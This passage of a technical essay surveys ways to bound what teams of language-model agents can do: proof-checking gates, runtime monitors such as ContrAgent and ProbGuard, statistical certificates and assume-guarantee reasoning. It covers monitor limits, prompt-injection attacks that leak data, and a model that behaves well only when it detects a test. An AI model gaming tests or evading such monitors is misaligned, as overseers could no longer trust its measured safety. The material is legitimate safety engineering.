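Suppose the purchasing contract limits total commitments to 100,000 dollars. The view shows a total of 60,000, and a buyer wants to pay 30,000 through a service that may add a fee of up to 500. The total can then reach at most 90,500, so the proof is one line of arithmetic. But if the view shows only this buyer's own commitments of 20,000, the proof has to cover the case where the other buyer has committed 80,000, which the contract allows. The buyer then can't justify paying even one dollar. Even an honest agent can do very little under this scheme if it has little information.

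### The four assumptions and Theorem 1

The state may change while a proof is being found and checked. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own routine, the control step, which starts the contract, waits, corrects the state, or ends the contract. Each proof covers up to *n* control steps after the view it relies on. The main theorem has the following assumptions.

- A1, sound checking: if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement holds under the axioms and interpretation of the chosen logic.
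- A2, coverage of state transitions: whenever a tool's model covers a call from some state, it admits every state that the running call can reach, at any moment. The same applies to the control step.
- A3, initialisation and control: from any active state that satisfies *C*, the control step passes only through states that satisfy *C*. From an inactive state, it can make the contract active only in a state that satisfies *C*. Its model covers all these starting states.
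- A4, execution integrity: the Airlock follows its published algorithm. Operations follow one another without gaps, and the Airlock records the state after each one and computes the views from that record. It runs a call at most once, within its window, and only if no other call has run since the view. The checker must also have accepted a proof of a statement that the Airlock formed itself.

Theorem 1 applies to any sequence of requests and proposed proofs. Under A1 to A4, if the contract starts, *C* is true at every instant from the start through the contract's closing, or forever if it never closes. The proof is again by induction.

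1. The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies *C*, by A2 and A3.
2. Suppose an operation begins in a state that satisfies *C*. If it is a control step, A3 makes *C* true in every state its model admits, and by A2 the model admits every state that the step really reaches.
3. If it is an agent's call, A4 means that the checker accepted a proof of the required statement, and A1 makes that statement true. The view came from an earlier state that satisfied *C*, and only control steps have run since. The proof covers every state they could have produced, including the one where the call now begins. *C* is therefore true in every state that the tool's model admits, and by A2 in every state that the call reaches.
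4. Operations follow one another without gaps, so the state at the end of one is the state at the start of the next.

This is stronger than the basic gate theorem because it also covers the states in the middle of a call. A payment that briefly exceeds the budget would violate it, even if the overspend is corrected before the call ends.

Most of the practical difficulty is in A2. If an agent could act outside the Airlock while a tool was running, the tool's model would have to include everything that agent might do. Assumption A7 rules this out by isolating the agent, so one justification of each tool covers all agents. A5 and A6 connect the recorded state to the outside world.

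A1 could fail because of checker bugs like those in Lean, since an untrusted agent writes the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest accepting a proof only if several independent checkers accept it, so the result is sound if any one of the checkers is sound.

A4 also deals with the two buyers who each read an empty ledger. Once buyer A has paid, buyer B's proof relies on a view from before that payment, so the Airlock rejects it and B has to start again from the new total. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system for a single agent and leave agents that share resources to a second paper. But Theorem 1 allows any sequence of requests, so it seems to cover two buyers who share one Airlock and one contract.

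### A bill that grows by itself

The control step is there to handle changes that nobody requests. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget *B*. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the most that the running jobs can cost per hour, and *h* the longest time needed to shut them down. The rule "*b* is at most *B*" is not enough, because the bill keeps rising during a shutdown. The contract instead requires

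*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*

which keeps enough money in reserve to stop. The control step may wait for a further period *p* only if *b* + *r*(*p* + *h*) ≤ *B*.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 dollars, the jobs cost up to 200 dollars an hour, and a shutdown takes up to half an hour. If the control step runs every six minutes, it can put off a shutdown until its next run only if the bill is at most 9,880 dollars, because six more minutes could add 20 dollars and the shutdown another 100. If the agent asks to double the number of jobs when the bill is 9,850 dollars, the Airlock has to refuse, even though the new jobs haven't cost anything yet, because a shutdown could then cost 200 dollars and bring the total to 10,050.

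### When a proof is better than a fixed rule

A simpler gate would apply a fixed rule to each call. For the family's trip, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps three nights within 2,000 euros, but it also rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which costs only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe gate that decides from the same view and tool models admits only calls whose required statement is true. So if the agent finds the proofs, no such gate can admit a call that the Airlock would reject.

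For a budget, this advantage is small. The gate can add up the total itself, as it does for the purchasing team, and a rule about the total doesn't need a nightly limit. Proofs become useful when a rule is too complicated for the gate to decide in general, such as a rule about all the possible consequences of changing a program. The agent can then search for a proof for the particular case, and the gate only has to check it.

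The contract can also protect the agent's owner. The Airlock holds 300 euros in escrow, so the family can't withhold the payment. It pays the agency once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step ends the contract and refunds the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked a version of the theory in Lean but left experiments to later work. They want a future evaluation to measure whether contracts capture what people intended, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether useful work gets done with acceptable overhead. They also want it to report completed tasks alongside violations, so that a system can't succeed by rejecting everything. Until someone runs such an evaluation, there is no evidence that agents can work under the design, even though its theorem is strong.

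### Other designs

Most other gates apply their own rules instead of checking the agent's proof. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent, by Shi and others, limits an agent's tool privileges. Agent Contracts, by Ye and Tan, sets budgets, deadlines and terms for delegating work.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks sequences of calls. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer, similar to a small operating system, for agents that write new tools for themselves and start other agents. Sterling calls the architecture with a meta-agent Agentic Redux.

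| Design | Form of the rules | When the software checks | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition and response | At each tool call | The call and its current context |
| Progent | Privilege policies | At each tool call | What the agent may do with each tool |
| Agent Contracts | Budgets, deadlines and delegation terms | When an agent requests a new call | Resources and time used so far |
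| ContrAgent | Temporal logic | Before each call, and again when its result arrives | The call and the earlier calls |
| Agentic Redux | Invariants written as code | Before each change of the shared state | The whole shared state |
| Agent libOS | Permissions, task limits, budgets and data labels | Where the software touches a resource | Several conditions that must all hold |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Any precise statement | Before each call | A proof that covers every modelled outcome |

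When a limit is checked matters most for resources. Ciliberto and colleagues note that Agent Contracts distinguishes between stopping future calls and preventing an overrun within a call. Suppose an agent may use a million tokens and has used 990,000. If the software checks the total only before each call, it will allow the next one, which may use 40,000 tokens and bring the total to 1,030,000. To enforce the limit exactly, the gate needs an upper bound on what a call can use and must reserve that amount first, as it does for purchases.

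The meta-agent in Agentic Redux sees the whole state, so a buyer can propose a payment without knowing what the other buyer has spent, even though the proposing buyer couldn't prove that the payment was safe. The disadvantage is that the buyer learns something from each refusal about the spending it can't see.

In Agent libOS, an agent may change what it can ask for, but this never widens its authority over existing resources. The software admits an operation only if the process is live, it holds the right permission, the operation is within the limits of the current task, policy or a person allows it, and the budget covers it. A person's approval therefore can't make up for a missing permission. An agent that starts another agent can't give it more authority than it has itself.

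Agent libOS also has a rule for crashes. If it sent an action but has no confirmed result, it marks the outcome as unknown. It may request a receipt if the outside service offers one, but it may not simply repeat the action. For the purchasing team, this would prevent a second payment when the bank's reply gets lost.

### Rules about sequences

Suppose a buyer makes the call "pay invoice 12, 5,000 dollars" in two runs, and the reviewing agent has approved the invoice in only one of them. A check that uses only the call must give the same answer in both runs, so it either blocks a legitimate payment or allows a forbidden one. Better rules for individual calls don't help, because the call doesn't show whether the invoice was approved.

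Kekatos and colleagues give a more serious example. An agent planning medical evacuation flights requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the amended list includes ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not fly under the marking. A monitor has to combine the marking, the cargo and the aircraft's position to detect the violation.

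Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with a simpler check on individual calls, which they built in the style of AgentSpec. On nine harmful sequences and nine harmless ones, the simpler check missed 67% of the harmful sequences and wrongly refused a call in 33% of the harmless ones. The full monitor made no errors. Because they designed both the test cases and the simpler check, the figures don't measure AgentSpec itself. But the simpler check did make both kinds of error that one would expect from the argument about the invoice.

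ContrAgent handles sequences by keeping a summary of the past for each rule. One such rule might be that nobody may issue a refund before approval.

1. Before a call runs, ordinary code sets a fixed list of predicates to true or false, such as "this is a refund" and "the amount is at most 42 dollars".
2. These values advance a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states. For this rule, it needs only "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated".
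3. If the call would make the rule impossible to satisfy, the gate refuses it and restores the automaton's previous state.
4. The agent receives a message that explains the refusal, such as an instruction to check the refund policy first.

The gate theorem then applies, because the automaton's state is part of the system's state and "no automaton is in a violated state" is an ordinary invariant. The work per call doesn't grow with the length of the run.

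Each ContrAgent rule also separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee by the agent. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming another service supplies valid authorisations. An operator can then tell whether the agent or the service was at fault. ContrAgent can remind an agent at the end of a session that a required follow-up is missing, but it can't make the agent complete the follow-up.

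### Measured results

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permit the request in some tasks and forbid it in others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had 40 tasks in each field.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
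|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The judge and ContrAgent blocked the same share of forbidden tasks, but the judge also blocked most permitted ones. The difference between prompting and ContrAgent grew with the number of rules. The prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks with at least ten constraints, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every level of difficulty.

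With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share that prompting blocked fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98% with the same rules, as one would expect if enforcement doesn't depend on the model.

One reason for caution is that two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's software. A more important reason is that SOPBench supplies its procedures as a structured list of constraints, so much of the work of interpreting a written policy was already done. A company starting from a twenty-page purchasing manual would probably get worse results.

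ContrAgent protected less completely against prompt injection, in which text from an email or web page misdirects an agent. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models and found that rules written without knowledge of the attacks would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The rules took each task's legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference data, which a real company wouldn't have. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call, so a gate on tool calls couldn't have stopped them.

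The tests of Agent libOS used scripted plans in place of a language model. In 33 tasks, the full system performed none of its 119 recorded effects without authority and refused none that it should have allowed. A wrapper that passed tool calls straight through performed 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. Removing one protection at a time also caused failures. When a new agent could inherit authority without the usual limits, the system performed one unauthorised effect.

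These are tests, not proofs, and they depend on a large trusted base that includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the people who approve requests. The proof of seL4, a far smaller program, took many person-years. Zhang presents the results as facts about these tasks, not as estimates of general risk. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent completed every task and stayed within its authority.

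### The price

Kekatos and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of blocked work, from 400 simulated evacuation missions. The planner aimed to get casualties treated as fast as possible and wasn't given the rules about sharing medical records. Without the monitor, it delivered the record in every mission but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the monitor, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the 60 missions that failed, no permitted hospital was within reach, so any planner that obeyed the rules would also have failed. In the other missions where the monitor blocked an action, the planner recovered, with a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

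That planner was an ordinary program written to handle each kind of refusal. A language model may respond less well. In a small experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a very weak model by current standards, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when nobody was attacking the agent. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes gave up after a refusal when it could have tried again. Newer models would presumably do better.

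A gate can also reveal that nobody has been following a rule. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, an older model. In 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the right outcome, the model had written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. If a company switched on a gate that enforced this rule, the gate would refuse at least one action in almost every successful run. A company would be sensible to replay old records through a new gate before switching it on, and then decide which rules it wants.

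The check itself causes little delay, taking about 5 microseconds per event in the evacuation tests, much less than a language model needs to write a sentence. Proof-Carrying Contracts could be much slower, because the agent has to find a proof before its window closes. Some true statements have proofs that are hard to find, and no procedure can decide all the statements the system allows people to write.

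Writing the rules probably takes more effort than running them. Kekatos and colleagues needed only about forty new lines to move their monitor from medical evacuation to military supply, but they had deliberately built the second set of test cases to mirror the first. ContrAgent has a language model draft each rule, then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Sterling has a human expert describe the field formally and a language model derive the agents' roles and the invariants from that description. Each policy rule yields at least one invariant, and the conditions that must hold before a process can start yield more. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, someone also has to describe everything each tool might do. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, so that a payment tool with its description and proofs could serve many contracts.

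### Changing the rules

To let a company change its budget, the proof can treat the limit as a variable *L*, with the invariant *s + r* ≤ *L*. The gate then needs one more transition, "set the limit to *L′*", which it admits only if the budget owner requests it and *s + r* ≤ *L′*. Every transition still preserves the invariant, but the guarantee is now that commitments never exceed the current limit, rather than 100,000 dollars. If an agent could raise the limit, the theorem would still be true but would not protect the company from overspending.

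For this reason, the designs keep agents from controlling the rules. In Agent libOS, only the operator who sets up the system can change the semantic policy. Neither the agents' tools nor the graphical and command-line interfaces can change it. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the parties sign the contract and check that the Airlock is running the expected software before the agent starts.

Tightening a rule needs more care than relaxing it. Suppose the company has committed 90,000 dollars and wants to reduce the limit to 80,000. That total already violates the new rule, so the induction can't start. A gate that only checked whether the resulting state satisfies the new rule would even block the release of a 5,000 dollar reservation, because the total would still be 85,000. The company needs a temporary rule that lets it pay or release existing reservations but not make new ones. If releases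 bring the total down to 80,000, it can switch to the new limit.

New rules can also conflict with old ones. ContrAgent reports the smallest sets of rules that no run could satisfy together. This catches a rule that requires a refund and another that forbids it, but it doesn't show whether the remaining rules allow useful work.

| Change | What someone has to do again |
|---|---|
| A new language model or prompt | Nothing in the proof, but measure how much useful work gets through |
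| A new budget figure | Check that the current state satisfies the new rule |
| A new rule | Prove that every transition preserves it, and check it against the other rules |
| A new tool | Describe its possible effects, and check every rule against them |
| A bank or supplier changes its service | Check that the tool's description still covers everything the service can do |
| New code in the gate | Repeat the proof or the tests of that code |

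The entry for a new model depends on isolation. If the new model has access to something the old one didn't, such as a browser with a saved password, the company has also added a tool. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend keeping a tree that connects each guarantee to its assumptions and to the people responsible for them. When a payment provider changes its access rules, the tree shows which contracts need to be reviewed.

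### The objection that this isn't about the model

A theorem that holds for every possible agent gives no information about any particular one. The budget proof doesn't show that the buyers are honest, understand the company's needs, or would behave well without the gate. A buyer could follow every rule and still spend all 100,000 dollars on chairs the company doesn't need.

But the company asked only how much money its agents could commit, and the theorem gives the maximum even for the worst agent it could install. The objection has more force when the gate doesn't record the harm, as with bad advice in a message to a colleague. The company then depends on the model's training and on people who check its work.

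The company can therefore set the budget according to how much it could afford to lose to a very bad buyer, since the gate enforces that limit. It should choose between models by testing how well each one buys.

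## Guarantees stated as probabilities

A gate can cap what the purchasing team spends, but it can't determine whether a message to a supplier is deceptive. Compliance with a rule against deception depends on what the model writes, and nobody can yet prove that a language model will always comply. Testing can support the weaker claim that the model breaks the rule in at most a certain share of runs on a stated kind of work, with a stated level of confidence.

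*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls such a claim a certificate. It consists of a bound, the assumptions behind it, and a scope (the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected). The certificate doesn't apply outside that scope, even if only the model version has changed.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the company gives a buying agent 3,000 independent test tasks, picked at random from the kind of work it will do. People read every message and find no deception. If each run has probability *q* of a violation, the chance of no violations in 3,000 runs is (1 − *q*)^3000, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.1% and less when *q* is higher. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is at most about 0.1% per run.

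The 95% means that a company following this procedure will state too low a bound at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. It is not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what the company had reason to believe beforehand.

Even at a rate of 0.1%, the risk accumulates over many runs. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 further runs would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean runs aren't enough to establish that.

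Stricter bounds need many more runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, and the last column uses the lower figure.

| Bound to establish, at 95% confidence | Runs needed if all are clean | Runs needed if one has a violation | Cost of the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | about 1,500 dollars |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 15,000 dollars |
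| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 15 million dollars |

A company could probably afford the second row but not the third, especially if it has to repeat the test for every new model.

### A contract with hard and soft conditions

The contract in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) has four parts and combines rules that matter at every step with rules that can fail briefly without much harm.

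- Preconditions must be true before the agent starts.
- Hard conditions must be true at every step. Some concern the state and others concern the agent's actions.
- Soft conditions may fail for a short time.
- A recovery mechanism assigns corrective actions to a failed soft condition, such as asking the model to rewrite its message.

Let *H*(*t*) be the fraction of hard conditions that are true at step *t*, and *S*(*t*) the fraction of soft conditions. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies the contract over a session of *T* steps if both of these statements are true whenever the preconditions hold:

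- with probability at least *p*, *H*(*t*) = 1 at every step from 0 to *T*;
- with probability at least *p*, whenever *S*(*t*) falls below 1 − δ, it is back at 1 − δ or above within *k* steps, and before the session ends.

For the purchasing team, let a session be one working day, with *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.25 and *k* = 3. The hard conditions are that commitments stay within 100,000 dollars and that no message reveals a competitor's quote. The four soft conditions are that messages are polite, every order includes a reason, every order above 5,000 dollars has two quotes, and the team answers every supplier's question within an hour.

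Suppose a buyer sends a rude message and places an order without a reason at step 40. *S* is then 0.5, which is below 0.75, so the team has to repair at least one of the two by step 43. If the repair takes until step 44, the day counts as a failure of the soft part. A leaked quote at any step is a failure of the hard part, and no later action can repair it.

Under this definition, *p* = 0.99 allows a quote to leak on two or three working days a year. With δ = 0.25, any one soft condition can fail all day, so a buyer that never collects a second quote still complies if it does everything else right. A company that cares about second quotes should set δ to 0. The contract also gives both hard conditions the same *p*, although a gate can enforce the budget in every session and only the condition against leaking quotes needs a probability.

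The definition contains no confidence level, since *p* is the true probability. A test can support a value of *p* only at some confidence level. Supporting *p* = 0.99 at 95% confidence takes 299 clean sessions. Thirty clean sessions, the number per condition in Bhardwaj's power calculation, would support only *p* = 0.905 or so at the same level.

A person or a model also has to judge whether each condition held. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged twelve conditions after every turn, so the results reflect its judgments. If a judge misses half of all leaks, a measured bound of 0.1% on the rate of leaks corresponds to an actual bound of 0.2%.

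### How much recovery helps

Bhardwaj includes recovery because small risks also add up within a session. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, completes 100 steps without a failure only 36.6% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step. Over 100 steps these chances sum to 5%, so the session has at least a 95% chance of finishing without an unrepaired failure.

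Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, which is somewhat misleading because the linear expression is only a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability of success is 0.9995 to the power of the number of steps. This still decays exponentially, though about twenty times more slowly, and falls below 1% after 10,000 steps.

### ProbGuard: estimating risk during a run

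A test before deployment gives one violation rate for all runs, but some runs are riskier than others. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk in the current run so that software can intervene before a violation.

1. An expert chooses a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Their truth values together form an abstract state.
2. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 moves from the state with the stove off lead to the state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%. It can also give a small probability to moves that are possible but never appeared in the records.
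3. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker uses it to compute the probability that the run will stay safe.
4. If that probability falls below a threshold θ during a run, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose a buyer is waiting for the bank to confirm a payment. In the records, the confirmation arrives at 80% of such steps, nothing happens at 15%, and the buyer sends the payment again at 5%. If *v* is the probability of an eventual double payment, then *v* = 0.05 + 0.15*v*, so *v* is about 5.9%. The run stays safe with probability 94.1%, so a monitor with θ = 0.95 would intervene.

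Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but the agent then leaves most of its work undone. Warnings look like a better compromise, since they cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and keep 80% of the completed tasks.

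A second experiment used driving software that contains no language model. With θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned at most 15.84 seconds ahead, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. The longer warning is therefore of little use, because the monitor raised an alarm whether or not the scenario was safe.

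These experiments don't establish a bound on the violation rate. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that certifying the predicted probability to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the method. The certificate would still cover only sampling error, not error from a poor choice of states. If buyers mostly resend payments in the third hour of waiting, the chain above still gives 5.9% for both the first hour and the third. The company could add the waiting time to the state, but would then have to estimate more transitions.

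The chain also describes an agent without a monitor, so it can't predict how the agent will respond to a warning. The 14.07% in the table measures that response. ProbGuard is best understood as an alarm with measurable usefulness.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose separate checks at three stages of an agent's work. They argue that no single check is enough because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Software can compare a plan with company policy before the agent acts, but it can check whether the surroundings are suitable only after observing them, and whether each movement is safe only once the agent is moving.

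Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer has a contract, and what one layer guarantees is what the next one assumes. The probability that a run is safe is then

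*P*(safe) = *p*(*U*) × *p*(*O* given *U*) × *p*(*F* given *O* and *U*)

where *U*, *O* and *F* mean that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if failures in different layers are related. If the company knows only the three separate rates, it can still conclude that *P*(safe) is at least *p*(*U*) + *p*(*O*) + *p*(*F*) − 2.

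Suppose that in 10,000 test runs the first guarantee holds in 9,900, the first two in 9,850, and all three in 9,840. Multiplying the rates at which each guarantee holds when the earlier ones have held gives 0.990 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 0.984. The company could have found the same figure by dividing 9,840 by 10,000. The separate factors show where runs fail. They also let separate teams test separate layers, provided each team tests its layer on cases that passed the earlier ones. Multiplying results from ordinary cases would assume that the layers fail independently.

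Testing the layers separately also gives a weaker bound than testing the whole system. If each of the three layers passes 3,000 tests without a failure and the company wants 95% confidence in the combined bound, it can allot a third of the 5% error to each layer. This gives a bound of about 0.14% for each layer and about 0.41% for the whole system. With 3,000 end-to-end tests and no failures, the bound would be 0.1%.

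Bensalem and colleagues present an architecture and illustrate it with numbers that were not measured on a working system. The architecture covers only one agent, so it does not address how the failures of several agents combine.

### Where the premises fail

All these calculations assume that the test runs are a fair sample of the agent's later work. That assumption can fail in several ways.

The runs may be dependent. If the 3,000 tasks came in 30 batches, and every run in a batch saw the same supplier pages and behaved the same way, the company has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Counting steps as runs causes a similar error because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones.

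Tasks also change. Suppose 1% of the test orders involved new suppliers. An overall rate of 0.1% could then mean a rate of 10% among those orders and zero among the rest. If new suppliers later make up 20% of orders, the overall rate could rise to 2% even though the agent hasn't changed.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one supplier page in 10,000 contains wording that makes the agent reveal a quote. A test on 3,000 random pages has only a 26% chance of including such a page. A dishonest supplier that discovers the wording can put it on every page it sends, and the agent may then leak every time. The bound Emde and colleagues prove for their wrapper holds for every prompt, but they derive it from the wrapper's acceptance rule, not from a sample of runs.

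Model updates are a more ordinary problem. *AgentAssay* opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without telling anyone. Bensalem and colleagues say a contract's structure survives an update, but someone has to re-estimate its probabilities. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. His framework reports "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell, which is more accurate than forcing every test to pass or fail.

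Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If it behaves well in every test and badly only in real work, all 3,000 test runs will be clean, and more runs won't help. The calculation is still correct, but it describes only how the model behaves in tests. The company could instead check a random sample of completed real orders. That gives a valid bound as long as the model can't tell which orders people will check, though any violations in the sample will already have happened.

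### Tests that can stop at any time

The bound for 3,000 runs also holds only if the company chose that number in advance. In practice, people watch a dashboard and stop when the result looks good, which can push the error rate far above 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues use an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the testing stops.

Suppose the company wants to show that more than 99% of runs are clean. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each run, at odds that would be fair if exactly 99% were clean. After each run it multiplies its money by

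1 + λ(*y* − 0.99)

where *y* is 1 for a clean run and 0 for a violation. The stake λ has to be chosen before the run. With λ = 1, a clean run multiplies the money by 1.01 and a violation multiplies it by 0.01. The company issues a certificate if the money ever reaches 20 dollars.

If the chance of a clean run is never above 99%, whatever happened in earlier runs, the money can't grow on average. A theorem by Ville then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20, however often the company checks the results and whenever it stops.

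With λ = 1, the certificate takes 302 clean runs, nearly the same as the 299 for a fixed test, but a single violation adds more than 460 clean runs to that total. With λ = 0.5, it takes 601 clean runs, and a violation adds only about 137. A poor choice of stake delays the certificate but doesn't make it less reliable.

The test doesn't require a fixed number of runs or independence between them, but some kinds of dependence still matter. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a coin each morning to choose between a model that always complies and one that never does. Before the toss, every run that day has a 50% chance of being clean. Yet a test of whether the rate exceeds 50% can issue a certificate after eight clean runs on half of all days. The certificate is correct for that day's model but not for the arrangement as a whole, whose rate is only 50%.

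A certificate also remains in force once issued. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software kept one through 340 failures in a row. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, but it means the certificate describes only past behavior. The test therefore doesn't help if tasks change later, an adversary appears, the provider updates the model, or the model behaves well only in tests. The company needs a separate check for deterioration and has to repeat the certification test after each update.

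### Whether this is a guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability. They would prefer yes-or-no certificates where possible, but argue that no such certificate can cover a whole system that contains a language model, because the model's output is partly random and the environment is uncertain. Their point extends beyond language models, because even the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works, and hardware sometimes fails. Every guarantee about a physical system therefore has some chance of failing, and a statistical bound at least puts a number on that chance.

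The argument against calling a probabilistic bound a guarantee is that people expect a guarantee to hold every time. The budget proof covers any number of requests, but a bound of 0.1% per run still allows a violation in most batches of 1,000 runs. Engineers can also check the proof's premises before relying on it, by inspecting the gate's code and its access to the bank. The probabilistic bound assumes that future tasks will resemble the tests, which nobody can check in advance and an adversary will try to prevent.

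The objection seems right wherever somebody gains from a violation. The word "guarantee" is easier to defend for ordinary mistakes, as long as the company keeps sampling real work and states the rate, confidence and scope together. With 20,000 orders a year, a bound of 0.1% means at most about 20 bad messages on average. If each costs 500 dollars to fix, the company can set aside 10,000 dollars. If leaking a secret would ruin the company, it can't plan this way and should keep the secret from the agents altogether.

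## Whether guarantees for single agents hold for the group

A company can use tests to bound how often its buying agent breaks a rule and how often its reviewing agent misses a mistake. A guarantee about the team has to combine these two bounds, and the result depends on how the agents rely on each other. The budget proof avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about any agent. For rules that a gate can't check, a guarantee about the team has to start from guarantees about each member.

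### Promises that depend on each other

In assume-guarantee reasoning, one shows that each agent meets its guarantee if the others meet theirs, and concludes that all the guarantees hold. This inference is sound for some kinds of guarantee, although it looks circular.

Suppose the buyer and the reviewer pass an order back and forth, and either may edit it before returning it. The company wants no version of the order to exceed 10,000 dollars. Each agent has a guarantee that it will send no version above this limit as long as it has received none above it.

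Suppose some version exceeds the limit, and take the first one that does. The agent that sent it had received only acceptable versions until then, so its promise applied, and it broke that promise. If both agents keep their promises, there can be no first violation and hence no violation at all. This is the same induction as in the budget proof, except that each agent is responsible for its own steps.

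The circular argument requires that a violation happen at an identifiable moment, so it covers safety properties. It also requires that each agent's promise depend only on what the other agent did earlier. If either condition fails, the argument may not prove anything.

For example, suppose the buyer promises that an order's price is fair if the reviewer's verdict is right, and the reviewer promises that the verdict is right if the price is fair. The buyer submits an order for chairs at three times the market price, and the reviewer approves it. The price is unfair and the verdict is wrong, so neither promise's condition is met and neither promise is broken. This happens in a real team when the buyer skips a check, expecting the reviewer to do it, and the reviewer skips it, assuming the buyer already has.

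Liveness properties fail in a similar way. Suppose the buyer promises to send the order eventually once the reviewer confirms the budget, and the reviewer promises to confirm the budget eventually once the order arrives. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises. To prevent this, one of them has to make an unconditional promise. For example, the reviewer could promise to confirm the budget within an hour, whatever the buyer does.

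Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid circles by requiring that work only ever pass forward, from one agent to the next. They list four conditions for connecting agent A to agent B:

- A's output has the type that B expects.
- A's guarantees, together with a check on the handoff, imply everything that B assumes.
- A's rules allow nothing that B's rules prohibit.
- If A recovers from an error, the resulting state still satisfies B's assumptions.

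These conditions suit a research agent that hands a list of products to a buyer, but they don't directly cover a reviewer that can send orders back.

These four conditions are also enough only if each agent is certain to keep its contract. Language models comply only with some probability, so the original version of the framework multiplies the probabilities. If A and B each comply with 95% probability and the handoff succeeds with 99% probability, the chain should comply with at least 89% probability. This multiplication requires a fifth condition, that after a successful handoff B is equally likely to comply whether or not A did.

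### How often two agents fail together

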